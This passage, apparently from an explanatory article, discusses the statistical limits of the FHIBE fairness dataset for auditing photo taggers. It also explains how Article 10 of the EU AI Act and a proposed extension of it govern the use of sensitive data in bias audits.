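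FHIBE averages only about 24 people per country, so one more failure in a typical country changes that country's error rate by about four points. This makes it better suited to comparing large groups. It also can't replace a withdrawn dataset as evidence, because running FHIBE through a tagger shows how the tagger labels women and men, but not who was in the photos it was trained on.

EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, who may use such information when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They have to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that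 use them.

The original exception covers only high-risk systems, and a tagger for holiday photos is unlikely to count as one. Gender isn't on the list of sensitive categories, so the exception matters more for an audit by ethnicity than for one that compares women with men. Its safeguards also make independent audits harder than internal ones. A provider may not share the sensitive data with anyone else, and must delete the data once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended. An outside researcher who doubts the provider's result would have to collect new data to check it.
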